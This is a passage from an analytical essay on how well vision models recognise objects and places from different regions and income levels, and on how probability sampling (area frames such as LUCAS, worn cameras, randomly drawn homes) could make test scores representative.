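Recognition of landmarks improved most. For example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and the model trained on all languages got it right. Recognition of household objects improved much less, and on Dollar Street nearly all of the gain came from translating captions into English. The test uses English category names, so a model that has learned from Swahili captions what Kenyan stoves look like may still fail to connect them with the word "stove".

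The best evidence here for defenders of web data is that the income gap shrank by about 5 points without any new source of images. Part of the gap therefore came from a filter the collectors chose to apply, not from the web itself. But the remaining gap of 27 points between the richest and poorest homes is very large.

The wider data also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2 points and reduced Dollar Street accuracy for homes in North America and Europe, presumably because the model spent less of a fixed amount of training on Western pictures. Pouget and colleagues found a compromise: mixing five parts of English data with one part of the translated worldwide data. That model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only one, and 46.4% on landmarks.

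Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Meta CLIP 2*, tried to get rid of the trade-off. Multilingual CLIP models had tended to do worse than English-only ones on English tests, which they call the "curse of multilinguality". LAION's makers used an older CLIP model to filter pairs, but Chuang and colleagues match captions against a list of concepts in each language and limit how many pairs the most common concepts contribute. With a large model and a longer training run, training on worldwide captions raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points over the English-only version. So the loss that Pouget and colleagues measured isn't inevitable, at least for a developer with the extra computing power.

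Meta CLIP 2 also set records on multilingual tests, but these are a limited measure of how well a model handles images from different regions. One of them, Crossmodal-3600, has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. The pictures come from Open Images, a collection of Flickr photographs, and English-speaking tourists probably took most of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 pictures for the Arab world, 12 show cars. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their three models on this test when the captions were in English.

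### A hundred billion pairs

Size is easier to study separately, because a researcher can draw a small random sample from a large crawl and train on both. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest collection reported before. They removed harmful images and personal information but didn't filter by quality or language. They then trained models on the whole collection and on random samples of 1% and 10%. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in all, so a model trained on the smallest sample went through it 100 times. These are the results for the largest model (in percent):

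| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Dollar Street | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Dollar Street, poorest homes | 32.3 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Dollar Street, richest homes | 64.5 | 66.9 | 66.1 |
| GeoDE, Africa | 91.5 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| GeoDE, Europe | 95.2 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| Landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Naming the country of a Dollar Street picture | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

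The case that extra data helps recognition more outside the West than inside it is weak. Wang and colleagues conclude that going from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs does little for Western tests but significantly improves results on culturally diverse ones. That is true of the culturally diverse tests taken together, but they include both naming objects and naming countries. For the largest model, the tenfold increase added 0.7 points on ImageNet, 1.2 on naming Dollar Street objects and 1.3 on landmarks, compared with 5.4 on telling which country a Dollar Street picture came from. For the middle-sized model, accuracy at naming Dollar Street objects fell by about a point.

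The gap between rich and poor homes hardly changed, going from 32.2 points with a billion pairs to 32.1 with a hundred billion. Scores for the poorest homes rose 1.8 points with this hundredfold increase in data, or 0.9 for each tenfold increase. By a crude extrapolation, they would need about 35 more tenfold increases to reach the level of the richest homes today, and the Internet may not hold enough pictures for even one. There was little reason to expect the gap to close, because a larger random sample has the same proportion of poor homes.

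The results on GeoDE are more favourable, with the gap between the best and worst regions falling from 3.6 points to 2.7. It was 7.1 points for the original CLIP model that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. Between that model and the one with the 2.7-point gap, the error rate for African pictures fell from 21.3% to 6.4%, but it went from 1.5 times the European rate (14.2%) to 1.7 times (3.75%). African pictures therefore produce far fewer mistakes than in 2021, but a slightly larger share of those that remain. I would not call the gap closed, nor would I call it wider.

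When Wang and colleagues used CLIP to filter their crawl down to 5 billion English image-text pairs, the model did best on Western tests but worse on culturally diverse ones. They had more success repeating the pairs in seven rarer languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, which together made up about 0.8% of the collection, until each made up 1%. This improved results in those languages and on culturally diverse tests, with little loss in the common languages.

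### Pictures chosen for their place

Richards and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns visual features into names, on Dollar Street pictures. Accuracy on other Dollar Street pictures rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Because the features hadn't changed, they must already have distinguished most of these objects. Much of the original error came from matching features to the wrong names, which fits the problem with labels such as "washing machine".

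It is less certain that the benefit carries over to other pictures. In the main results, the same retraining cut the gap on GeoDE from 4.9 points to 1.6, but an appendix table for what appears to be the same experiment gives a gap of 4.3 points after retraining. Average accuracy on GeoDE rose by about 11 points in both.

In another experiment, they trained a network further on Dollar Street samples of equal size, in which the Western share ranged from half to all of the pictures. The gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled as the Western share grew. Since the number of pictures stayed the same, the mix of places must have widened the gap.

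Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that adding GeoDE's pictures to ImageNet training data improved accuracy by 9.0% on Dollar Street and 20.9% on GeoDE pictures held back for testing. A few tens of thousands of chosen pictures can therefore do what billions of extra web pictures did not. However, GeoDE covers only 40 kinds of object.

### Locating a photograph and naming what is in it

Recent models have become very good at working out where photographs were taken, a task that seems to need knowledge of the whole world. In September 2026, Anthropic described its models as approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos", after comparing them with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people locate Google Street View images. Defenders of web data can fairly ask how a model that recognises back roads on every continent could know only part of the world.

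In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the claim for Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often have to locate photographs. They gave each model 52 pictures that nobody had published online and asked for one pair of coordinates for each picture. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the pictures within 25 kilometres, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre.

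Postma and Ramalho scored the answers with GeoGuessr's own formula and with a logarithmic score they added. GeoGuessr's formula rewards finding the general area and gives nearly the same score for an error of 500 metres as for one of 5 kilometres. On the logarithmic score, cutting the error tenfold adds the same amount at any distance. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time, which matters to investigators and even more to armies choosing targets.

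This is good evidence that the models do more than memorize pictures, since the pictures were new. But with only 52 pictures, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Dividing them among six regions would leave about nine for each, too few to measure a regional gap.

Geolocation also differs from recognition because it requires inferring a place from regional clues. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, a student and expert GeoGuessr player, located a picture of a road. A red hipped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the answer was Galicia. Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, a test built from GeoGuessr maps, likewise depends on clues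 such as road signs, vegetation, architecture and licence plates.

A model can locate a picture from any one of these clues alone, but to name a stove it has to find the stove and disregard how stoves differ between countries. Regional differences that make a photograph easy to locate therefore make the objects in it harder to recognise. For example, a model could tell from the walls and window that a kitchen is in Kenya but mistake the stove for a bucket.

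In studies of wider and larger crawls, models improved much more at naming the country where a picture was taken than at naming the object in it. When Pouget and colleagues added captions in all languages, accuracy on GeoDE rose by 14 points for countries and 0.2 points for objects. GeoDE's objects were already easy to name, so object accuracy had little room to improve. It had plenty of room on Dollar Street, where training on a hundred times as many image-text pairs added 10.9 points for countries and 2.6 for objects.

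Larger crawls evidently contain information about what homes look like in different countries, and models learn it. Together with the retraining result, this suggests that part of the remaining problem is that models fail to connect familiar-looking things with the right words, which is easier to fix than a lack of pictures.

However, a model's success on outdoor images is a poor guide to its success on indoor ones. GeoGuessr's images come from Google's cars, which photograph streets whether or not anyone thinks they are worth a picture, whereas most pictures of kitchens exist because someone chose to take them.

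## Drawing test images from physical places and daily life

Even street-view pictures are not a random sample of the world's views. To draw a random sample, a researcher needs a list of everything that could come up, or a procedure that gives each item a known chance of being selected. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that no such list exists for images. If they are right, critics and defenders of web data are both mistaken to compare image collections with "the world", because nobody can draw a random sample from it.

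### Why images have no sampling list

Goldman and Tsotsos define the target population as every image that could reach the model in its task, and the model's true accuracy as the share of these images it gets right.

There are more than 10^6,000,000 possible colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Most look like random noise, but by a very conservative estimate, at least 10^400 are images a camera could capture, which is too many to list and sample at random.

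Instead, test makers choose categories and fill each one with images they can get. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, as when an interviewer has to find 50 women over 60 but can choose which ones. The results are reliable only under strict conditions, for example that the choice within each group is close to random and that those who never take part resemble those who do. Nobody can check the second condition for images that never enter any collection. Test makers can add quotas for weather, country or skin colour, but this balances only the features they thought of.

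Meng's identity for large surveys shows how little bias it takes to spoil a very large test. For a test of n images from a population of N,

measured accuracy − true accuracy = r × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across the population, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it is at most 0.5. The correlation r, also taken across the population, is between whether an image is in the test and whether the model gets it right. Goldman and Tsotsos suppose that r is about 0.1 and that the test contains half of all images. The typical error is then up to 5 percentage points, no better than for a random sample of 100 images. For a population of 10^20 images, such a test would contain 5 × 10^19, far more than anyone will ever collect.

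This example exaggerates the difficulty, since r can't be as large as 0.1 when the test is a tiny part of the population. For a billion images out of 10^20, r can't exceed about 0.000003. But the conclusion still holds. In a test of that size, a correlation of 0.000001 would shift the measured accuracy by up to 16 points, and nobody could detect the correlation without already knowing the true accuracy or exactly how the images were selected.

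Random samples of images exist in narrow settings. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays hardly change from year to year, the collection works as a random sample of the ones it will take next. Using the collection to test a model for nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar, and each broader claim adds another assumption. By this reasoning, a test score is valid only for a stated population. A score for "the world" has no meaning until someone specifies which views of it to include and how much weight to give each.

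### Places, times and people do have lists

The X-ray example also suggests a reply, since the hospital has no list of possible X-rays, but its list of patients and dates was enough. Similarly, someone testing how well a model recognises Kenyan stoves can't list every view of a stove, but can list census areas, the households in each area and the hours of the day.

Suppose researchers randomly draw 100 of 5,000 areas, and then 10 of the 200 households in each. Every household has a 0.02 × 0.05 chance of being selected, or 1 in 1,000. The researchers visit each selected household at a randomly drawn hour and photograph the stove from where the cook stands. Every stove then has a known chance of being photographed, even though the researchers had no list of images to sample from. ObjectNet took a step toward this design by assigning viewpoints, and GeoDE by balancing regions, but neither drew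 homes at random.

The number of possible images then stops mattering. In a random sample, r² averages 1 ÷ (N − 1), which cancels the N in Meng's identity and leaves a standard error of about σ ÷ √n. With independent draws, that is at most 5 points for 100 photographs and 1.6 points for 1,000, whether the population has a million views or 10^400. (Ten stoves from the same area may resemble one another, so the stove survey would need somewhat more.)

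This reply doesn't answer all of the third view. Someone still has to decide which places and hours to list, and a random sample of practical size can't establish a very low failure rate. If a model makes no mistakes in n random trials, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Three hundred photographs without a mistake are enough to show a rate below about 1%. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target for road vehicles of at most one failure in 100 million driving hours. Showing that would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years of driving. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead, but they limit their argument to uses where someone must prove that failures are rare. A few hundred well-chosen homes would be enough to find out whether a model names 70% or 90% of stoves.

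### A grid over Europe

The largest working example is LUCAS, the Land Use/Cover Area frame Survey, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran every three years from 2006 to 2018 to collect land statistics across the European Union. An area frame is a list or grid of places covering a territory, from which statisticians draw sample points with known probability.

d'Andrimont, Yordanov and colleagues (2020), in *Harmonised LUCAS in-situ data and photos on land cover and use*, describe the procedure. The statisticians lay a grid over the whole EU with points 2 kilometres apart, which gives about 1.1 million points, each standing for 4 square kilometres. Analysts assign every point to one of ten land-cover classes from aerial or satellite images. From these classes the statisticians draw a second, smaller sample, taking a larger share of some classes than of others. In 2018 this sample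 had about 338,000 points, and surveyors went to some 240,000 of them.

At each point, the surveyor records what covers the land and how people use it, photographs the ground, and takes landscape photographs facing north, east, south and west. Because the directions are fixed, a surveyor has to photograph a concrete wall to the north even if there is a ruined castle to the north-east. The five surveys produced 5.4 million photographs.

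Some selection remains. Surveyors don't reach about 11% of the points, because they have no access or would have to walk for more than half an hour. Analysts classify another 16% from aerial images, because the land is unlikely to change or too difficult to get to. Surveyors also don't always take the pictures from the exact point, although their GPS records where they stood. The grid doesn't set the time of each picture, so LUCAS can't provide a random sample of nights.

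Unlike the share missing from a web crawl, the share of points that surveyors cannot reach is known to be 11%. Suppose a model makes errors at 20% of the reachable points. Its error rate over all points would be 17.8% if it got all the unreachable ones right and 28.8% if it got them all wrong. The analysts' land classes can narrow this range, because they show whether an unreachable point is in forest or marsh, and researchers can compare it with reachable points of the same class.

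Two studies tested vision models on these photographs, but in ways that lost the benefit of the random draw, and neither produced an error rate for Europe's land. *AgriBench* (Zhou and Ryo, 2024) used 1,784 of them, mainly of farmland and countryside, to test five models that handle both text and images. The models understood general farming content well but had trouble with specific problems such as diagnosing plant diseases, which again requires specialist knowledge. *Skyline variations allow estimating distance to trees on landscape photos* (Martinez-Sanchez, Borio and colleagues, 2022) ran a network trained on COCO's web photographs on LUCAS pictures without retraining it. To estimate how far away trees were, it kept 148 north-facing pictures with a clear strip of sky and trees directly beneath it. This suited its purpose, but it brought back the kind of selection that the compass directions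 had removed.

### One picture per map cell

It is cheaper to start with existing street photographs and thin them out by location than to send surveyors everywhere. OpenStreetView-5M, a 2024 set of 5.1 million street-view pictures, uses this method for its test images. Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pinpoint* that the dataset's makers divided the map into cells and took at most one test picture from each, so that a heavily photographed city centre couldn't dominate the test set. The makers also kept test pictures at least a kilometre from any training picture.

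The test measures how well a system can tell where a picture was taken, rather than what it shows. The makers' baseline named the right country for 68.0% of the pictures and the right city for 5.9%. Pinpoint, which looks up similar pictures with known locations and then ranks the candidates, reached 84.8% and 26.0%. Pinpoint's answer was within 25 kilometres for 35.6% of the street views, compared with 47.4% on an older test made of Flickr photographs. Chuzhoy and colleagues think the older Flickr tests probably ended up in the web data used to train models like CLIP. That could explain part of the difference, but Flickr users also photograph more landmarks than street-view cameras do.

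The one-kilometre rule separates the test pictures from this collection's training pictures, but Pinpoint also relies on SigLIP 2, which may have trained on web photographs of the same streets.

Taking one picture per cell gives equal weight to every cell that has pictures. Cells where nobody has driven or walked with a camera are still missing, and street views leave out the inside of every home. Each picture in a crowded cell has a small chance of being selected, while the only picture in a remote cell can be certain to be selected. That is reasonable if every cell should count equally, but choosing to count them equally is already a decision about the target population.

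### Which world the weights describe

Suppose, for example, that a territory has 10,000 rural cells and 500 urban ones. Researchers draw 100 cells of each kind at random and take one photograph in each, from a random spot in a random direction. If a model makes 30 errors on the rural photographs and 10 on the urban ones, its raw error is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

But each rural photograph stands for 100 cells and each urban one for only 5. If every cell should count equally,

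weighted error = (100 × 30 + 5 × 10) ÷ 10,500 = 29.0%.

The researchers set the selection probabilities themselves, so weighting removes the covariance term in the critic's formula without any guesswork. To find the standard error, let W be the share of all cells that are of one kind, e the error rate for that kind and n the number of photographs:

standard error = √(Σ W² × e × (1 − e) ÷ n)
= √(0.952² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100 + 0.048² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100)
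= 4.4 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 20.5% to 37.6%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the rural photographs. If the researchers had split the same total into 190 rural photographs and 10 urban ones, with the same error rates, the standard error would have been 3.2 points.

Now suppose that 80% of the people live in urban cells and 20% in rural ones, spread evenly across the cells of each type. Suppose also that a delivery robot spends 98% of its time in urban cells, and a camera on a tractor spends 99% of its time in rural ones. We then get four answers from the same 200 photographs.

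| What counts equally | Rural weight | Urban weight | Estimated error | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell of land | 95.2% | 4.8% | 29.0% | 4.4 |
| Each person | 20% | 80% | 14.0% | 2.6 |
| Each hour of the delivery robot's work | 2% | 98% | 10.4% | 2.9 |
| Each hour of the tractor's work | 99% | 1% | 29.8% | 4.5 |

The photographs and the map are the same in every row, yet a company that sells delivery robots can truthfully report an error of about 10% and a geographer 29%. Researchers can use geography to list places to sample, but they still have to choose which world the score should describe.

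The last two rows also depend on the robot and the tractor capturing the same views as a photographer standing in the same cell. A model might do much worse on images from a camera at knee height on a pavement, in which case the test would need pictures taken by the robot.

In real benchmarks, the choice of weights sometimes makes little difference. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tests whether image generators can draw a particular street. It compares generated pictures with real photographs of 112 stretches of street in 25 cities, taken from OpenStreetMap, a public map. Adding the street and neighbourhood names to the prompt raised the average similarity by 0.036 when every pairing of a model and a street counted equally, and by 0.042 when every city did. Neither weighting covers streets that few people photograph, because the benchmark includes only streets within 6 kilometres of a city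 centre that had at least 25 daylight photographs that passed filters for content and quality.

### Cameras worn through the day

If a test is meant to represent what people see, the natural unit to sample is an hour of someone's life rather than a square on a map. *The visual experience dataset* (Greene, Balas and colleagues, 2024) describes 717 recordings, totaling 244 hours, from 56 volunteers aged 7 to 46 who wore a head-mounted camera while they went about their activities. The wearer doesn't frame each picture, so the camera records whatever is in front of their head, including half-hidden objects and stretches of blank wall.

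Greene and colleagues found that existing neural networks were worse at classifying the scenes in these videos, especially inside private homes. This supports the critics, since people have the most control over what others can photograph in their own homes. But worn cameras also have an unusually wide field of view and move with the head, so the result can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the homes themselves.

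People still chose when to record, even though nobody framed the pictures. The project began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when outsiders couldn't enter the campuses, so many of the recordings show the lives of the researchers, their trainees and the people in their social bubbles. Participants chose their activities in consultation with the team and were not allowed to drive. For privacy and safety, the team limited recordings of work to office computer work. It also deliberately recorded less television and gaming than people watch and play, because hours of it look alike. Twelve people repeatedly walked the same quarter-mile path around a pond, which produced 135 of the 717 recordings.

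These were reasonable choices for a study of eye movements, but they mean that the frames are not a representative sample of anyone's day. Some of the imbalance is easy to correct. The American Time Use Survey found that people spend more than three hours a day on sedentary entertainment, so researchers could give more weight to the few recordings of people watching television. But reweighting can't account for the work of a nurse or a welder if nobody recorded it.

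The number of hours also makes the sample look larger than it is, since successive frames are nearly identical and one person's kitchen is the same kitchen every day. If each of m people supplies k frames, and c is the correlation between a model's errors on two frames from the same person, then

effective number of frames = m × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c).

If frames from the same person have a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), 5,600 frames, 100 from each of 56 people, provide about as much information as 514 independent frames. Recording the same people for longer would barely help, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed ten frames per person, or 560 in all.

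Privacy protections remove further material. Participants could pause the camera or delete anything they liked, and the team told them to ask permission from acquaintances in private places and to stop if a stranger objected. A university ethics board disallowed 116 recordings, more than a tenth of the 968 the team started with. Software then blurred bystanders' faces, catching over 99% of them in a sample of typical frames and over 87% in a check of the most difficult material. These protections are right, but people are more likely to switch off the camera in a bedroom than in a park, and the networks already did worst in homes. The missing moments are therefore probably harder than the recorded ones, a milder form of the critic's selection bias.

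A better design would draw people at random from a population register, pick random times in each person's week and ask for a short recording at each one. Some people would refuse, but the researchers could count the refusals and compare those who refused with those who took part by age, income and region.

### Photographs that were never online

A simpler way to get images from outside the web is to ask people for pictures they have never posted. In *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification*, Allgeuer, Ahrens and Wermter (2024) made a test set called World from 272 images that twelve people supplied from ten countries. Nearly all of the images had never been on the Internet. They used the set to test NOVIC, their system for naming the object in a picture without a list of categories.

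People scored NOVIC's answers, giving one point for correctly naming the main object and 0.8 for correctly naming something secondary. Close answers earned half as much. NOVIC scored 87.5% with the best image encoder and 78.9% with a weaker one. The version with the weaker encoder scored 72.0% on 1,000 pictures from the top of Wikipedia articles.

Pictures that had never been online were thus easier for the system than pictures from Wikipedia, one of the most visited websites. Critics who expect models to do worse on images from outside the Internet have to explain this result. One possible explanation is that Wikipedia covers many obscure subjects, while people tend to photograph things they can name. Another is that keeping a photograph offline protects it from being memorised, but the photograph can still look like many that are online.

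The 12 contributors also tried to cover as wide a range of things as possible, including odd and deceptive ones. That makes World a good collection of challenges, but nobody knows how common such things are in ordinary life, so the 87.5% figure can't be reweighted to give an estimate for a wider population.

Free naming also makes labelling laborious. Since any English noun might be a correct answer, the team couldn't list all the right answers in advance. They had to judge the answers that the models gave, and any new answers from a new model will need judging too. Across World and two other sets, this took 17,400 judgements by people and 112,000 by GPT-4o, an effort that Allgeuer and colleagues describe as "at the limit of feasibility".

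### Robots in real and simulated homes

A robot collects its own views as it moves, so sending it into homes it has never entered tests recognition in the conditions where people would use it. This also tests more than recognition, because a robot that fails to put a cup in a sink may have failed to see the cup, misjudged the distance or dropped it.

The remaining selection bias depends on how the researchers find the homes. Volunteers are likely to have space and tidy floors. Choosing households at random would be better, but each one requires a visit, a working robot and someone to reset the room between attempts. With 50 homes, one attempt in each and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so researchers could only tell which of two robots was better if the difference were large.

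*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) offers simulation as a way around this. The collection has more than 230,000 indoor scenes, including houses with up to ten rooms, and over 130,000 object models. Its benchmark covers eight tasks, such as picking up an object, opening a drawer and finding the way to something in another room, with about 2,000 trials for each. The researchers can also change one thing at a time, and they found that a robot's success depended heavily on the wording of the instruction, the starting position of its joints and whether something blocked a camera.

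On tasks that involved picking up, opening or closing things, control programs that did better in simulation also did better on real robots, with a correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that simulation can rank control programs, but much weaker evidence about how often each one will succeed on a real robot, because a correlation can be high even when the success rates differ. If three programs succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts and in 40%, 60% and 80% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1, but the simulation overstates every success rate by 20 percentage points.

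The simulated homes aren't a sample of real homes either. People built 120 of the scenes by hand, and software generated nearly all the others, about half of them with the help of a language model. Most of the object models come from Objaverse, a very large public collection of 3D models, and were filtered for things like texture quality and file size. The team then removed objects that jittered or overlapped with others, to make the physics work. A greasy stove wedged behind a broken chair could therefore be filtered out here too, though by different filters than on the web.

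The robotics researcher Sergey Levine objects more generally to substitutes for real-world data, such as simulations, videos of people and hand-held grippers. Readers in the discussion under his essay *Sporks of AGI* summarise his objection roughly as follows. A substitute teaches a robot something useful only where it overlaps with the real task, and this overlap shrinks as models become more capable and get better at telling the substitute from reality. Hiding the differences from a model weakens it, because it then can't use distinctions that matter. Substitutes should therefore supplement real data, not replace it.

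Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before they face strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real-world experience a robot needs. Another suggested that simulations might improve faster than models' ability to tell them from reality. Levine replied that quite a few readers had called the argument either obviously right or obviously wrong, in equal numbers.

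The argument is about training, and testing is a more favourable case for simulation, because a small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose researchers draw 2,000 homes at random, scan them into a simulator and run the robot in every scan. They then draw 50 of the homes at random and take the real robot there. An estimate of the true success rate is

(simulated success in all 2,000 homes) + (real success in the 50 homes − simulated success in the same 50).

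If the three figures are 60%, 40% and 55%, the estimate is 60 + 40 − 55 = 45%. The simulation can be wrong on average without biasing this estimate. If it also tends to succeed and fail in the same homes as the real robot, the estimate is more precise than one from the 50 visits alone. Kim and colleagues built one such copy, of their own kitchen, by hand. Building 2,000 would require a method that takes much less work, and 2,000 families would have to agree to have their homes scanned.

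### Cost and leakage

Testing a vision model on randomly sampled places need not be as expensive as a land survey like LUCAS, because it needs far fewer points. LUCAS requires over 700 surveyors and more than 400 pages of instructions, translated into 20 languages, because it has to measure small changes in land use across a continent. If visiting one randomly drawn place cost $50 (an invented figure), 1,000 visits would cost $50,000, less than GeoDE cost. The visits would produce far fewer pictures than GeoDE and be useless for training, but they would support a statement about a whole country.

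Once test pictures are published, crawlers can copy them, and a high score may again reflect a model's familiarity with the pictures. All the LUCAS photographs are on a public server, with a direct link to each one in the database. Allgeuer and colleagues have released their test sets, so World can no longer count as a set that was never online. Keeping a test private avoids this problem, but outsiders then can't check the labels, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the pictures to the company that runs it.

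An area frame makes this problem easier to manage, because researchers can publish the grid and the procedure and draw new points for every test. The new photographs differ from the old ones but come from the same population, so scores remain comparable apart from chance and real changes in the landscape.

Researchers can also use the design to detect leakage. Suppose they split 4,000 photographs at random, publish half and keep the other half private. Before publication, a model should do equally well on both halves, apart from chance. With an error rate of about 20%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 1.3 points. If a later model does 4 points better on the published half, it has very probably trained on the published photographs, and its score on the private half is more reliable.
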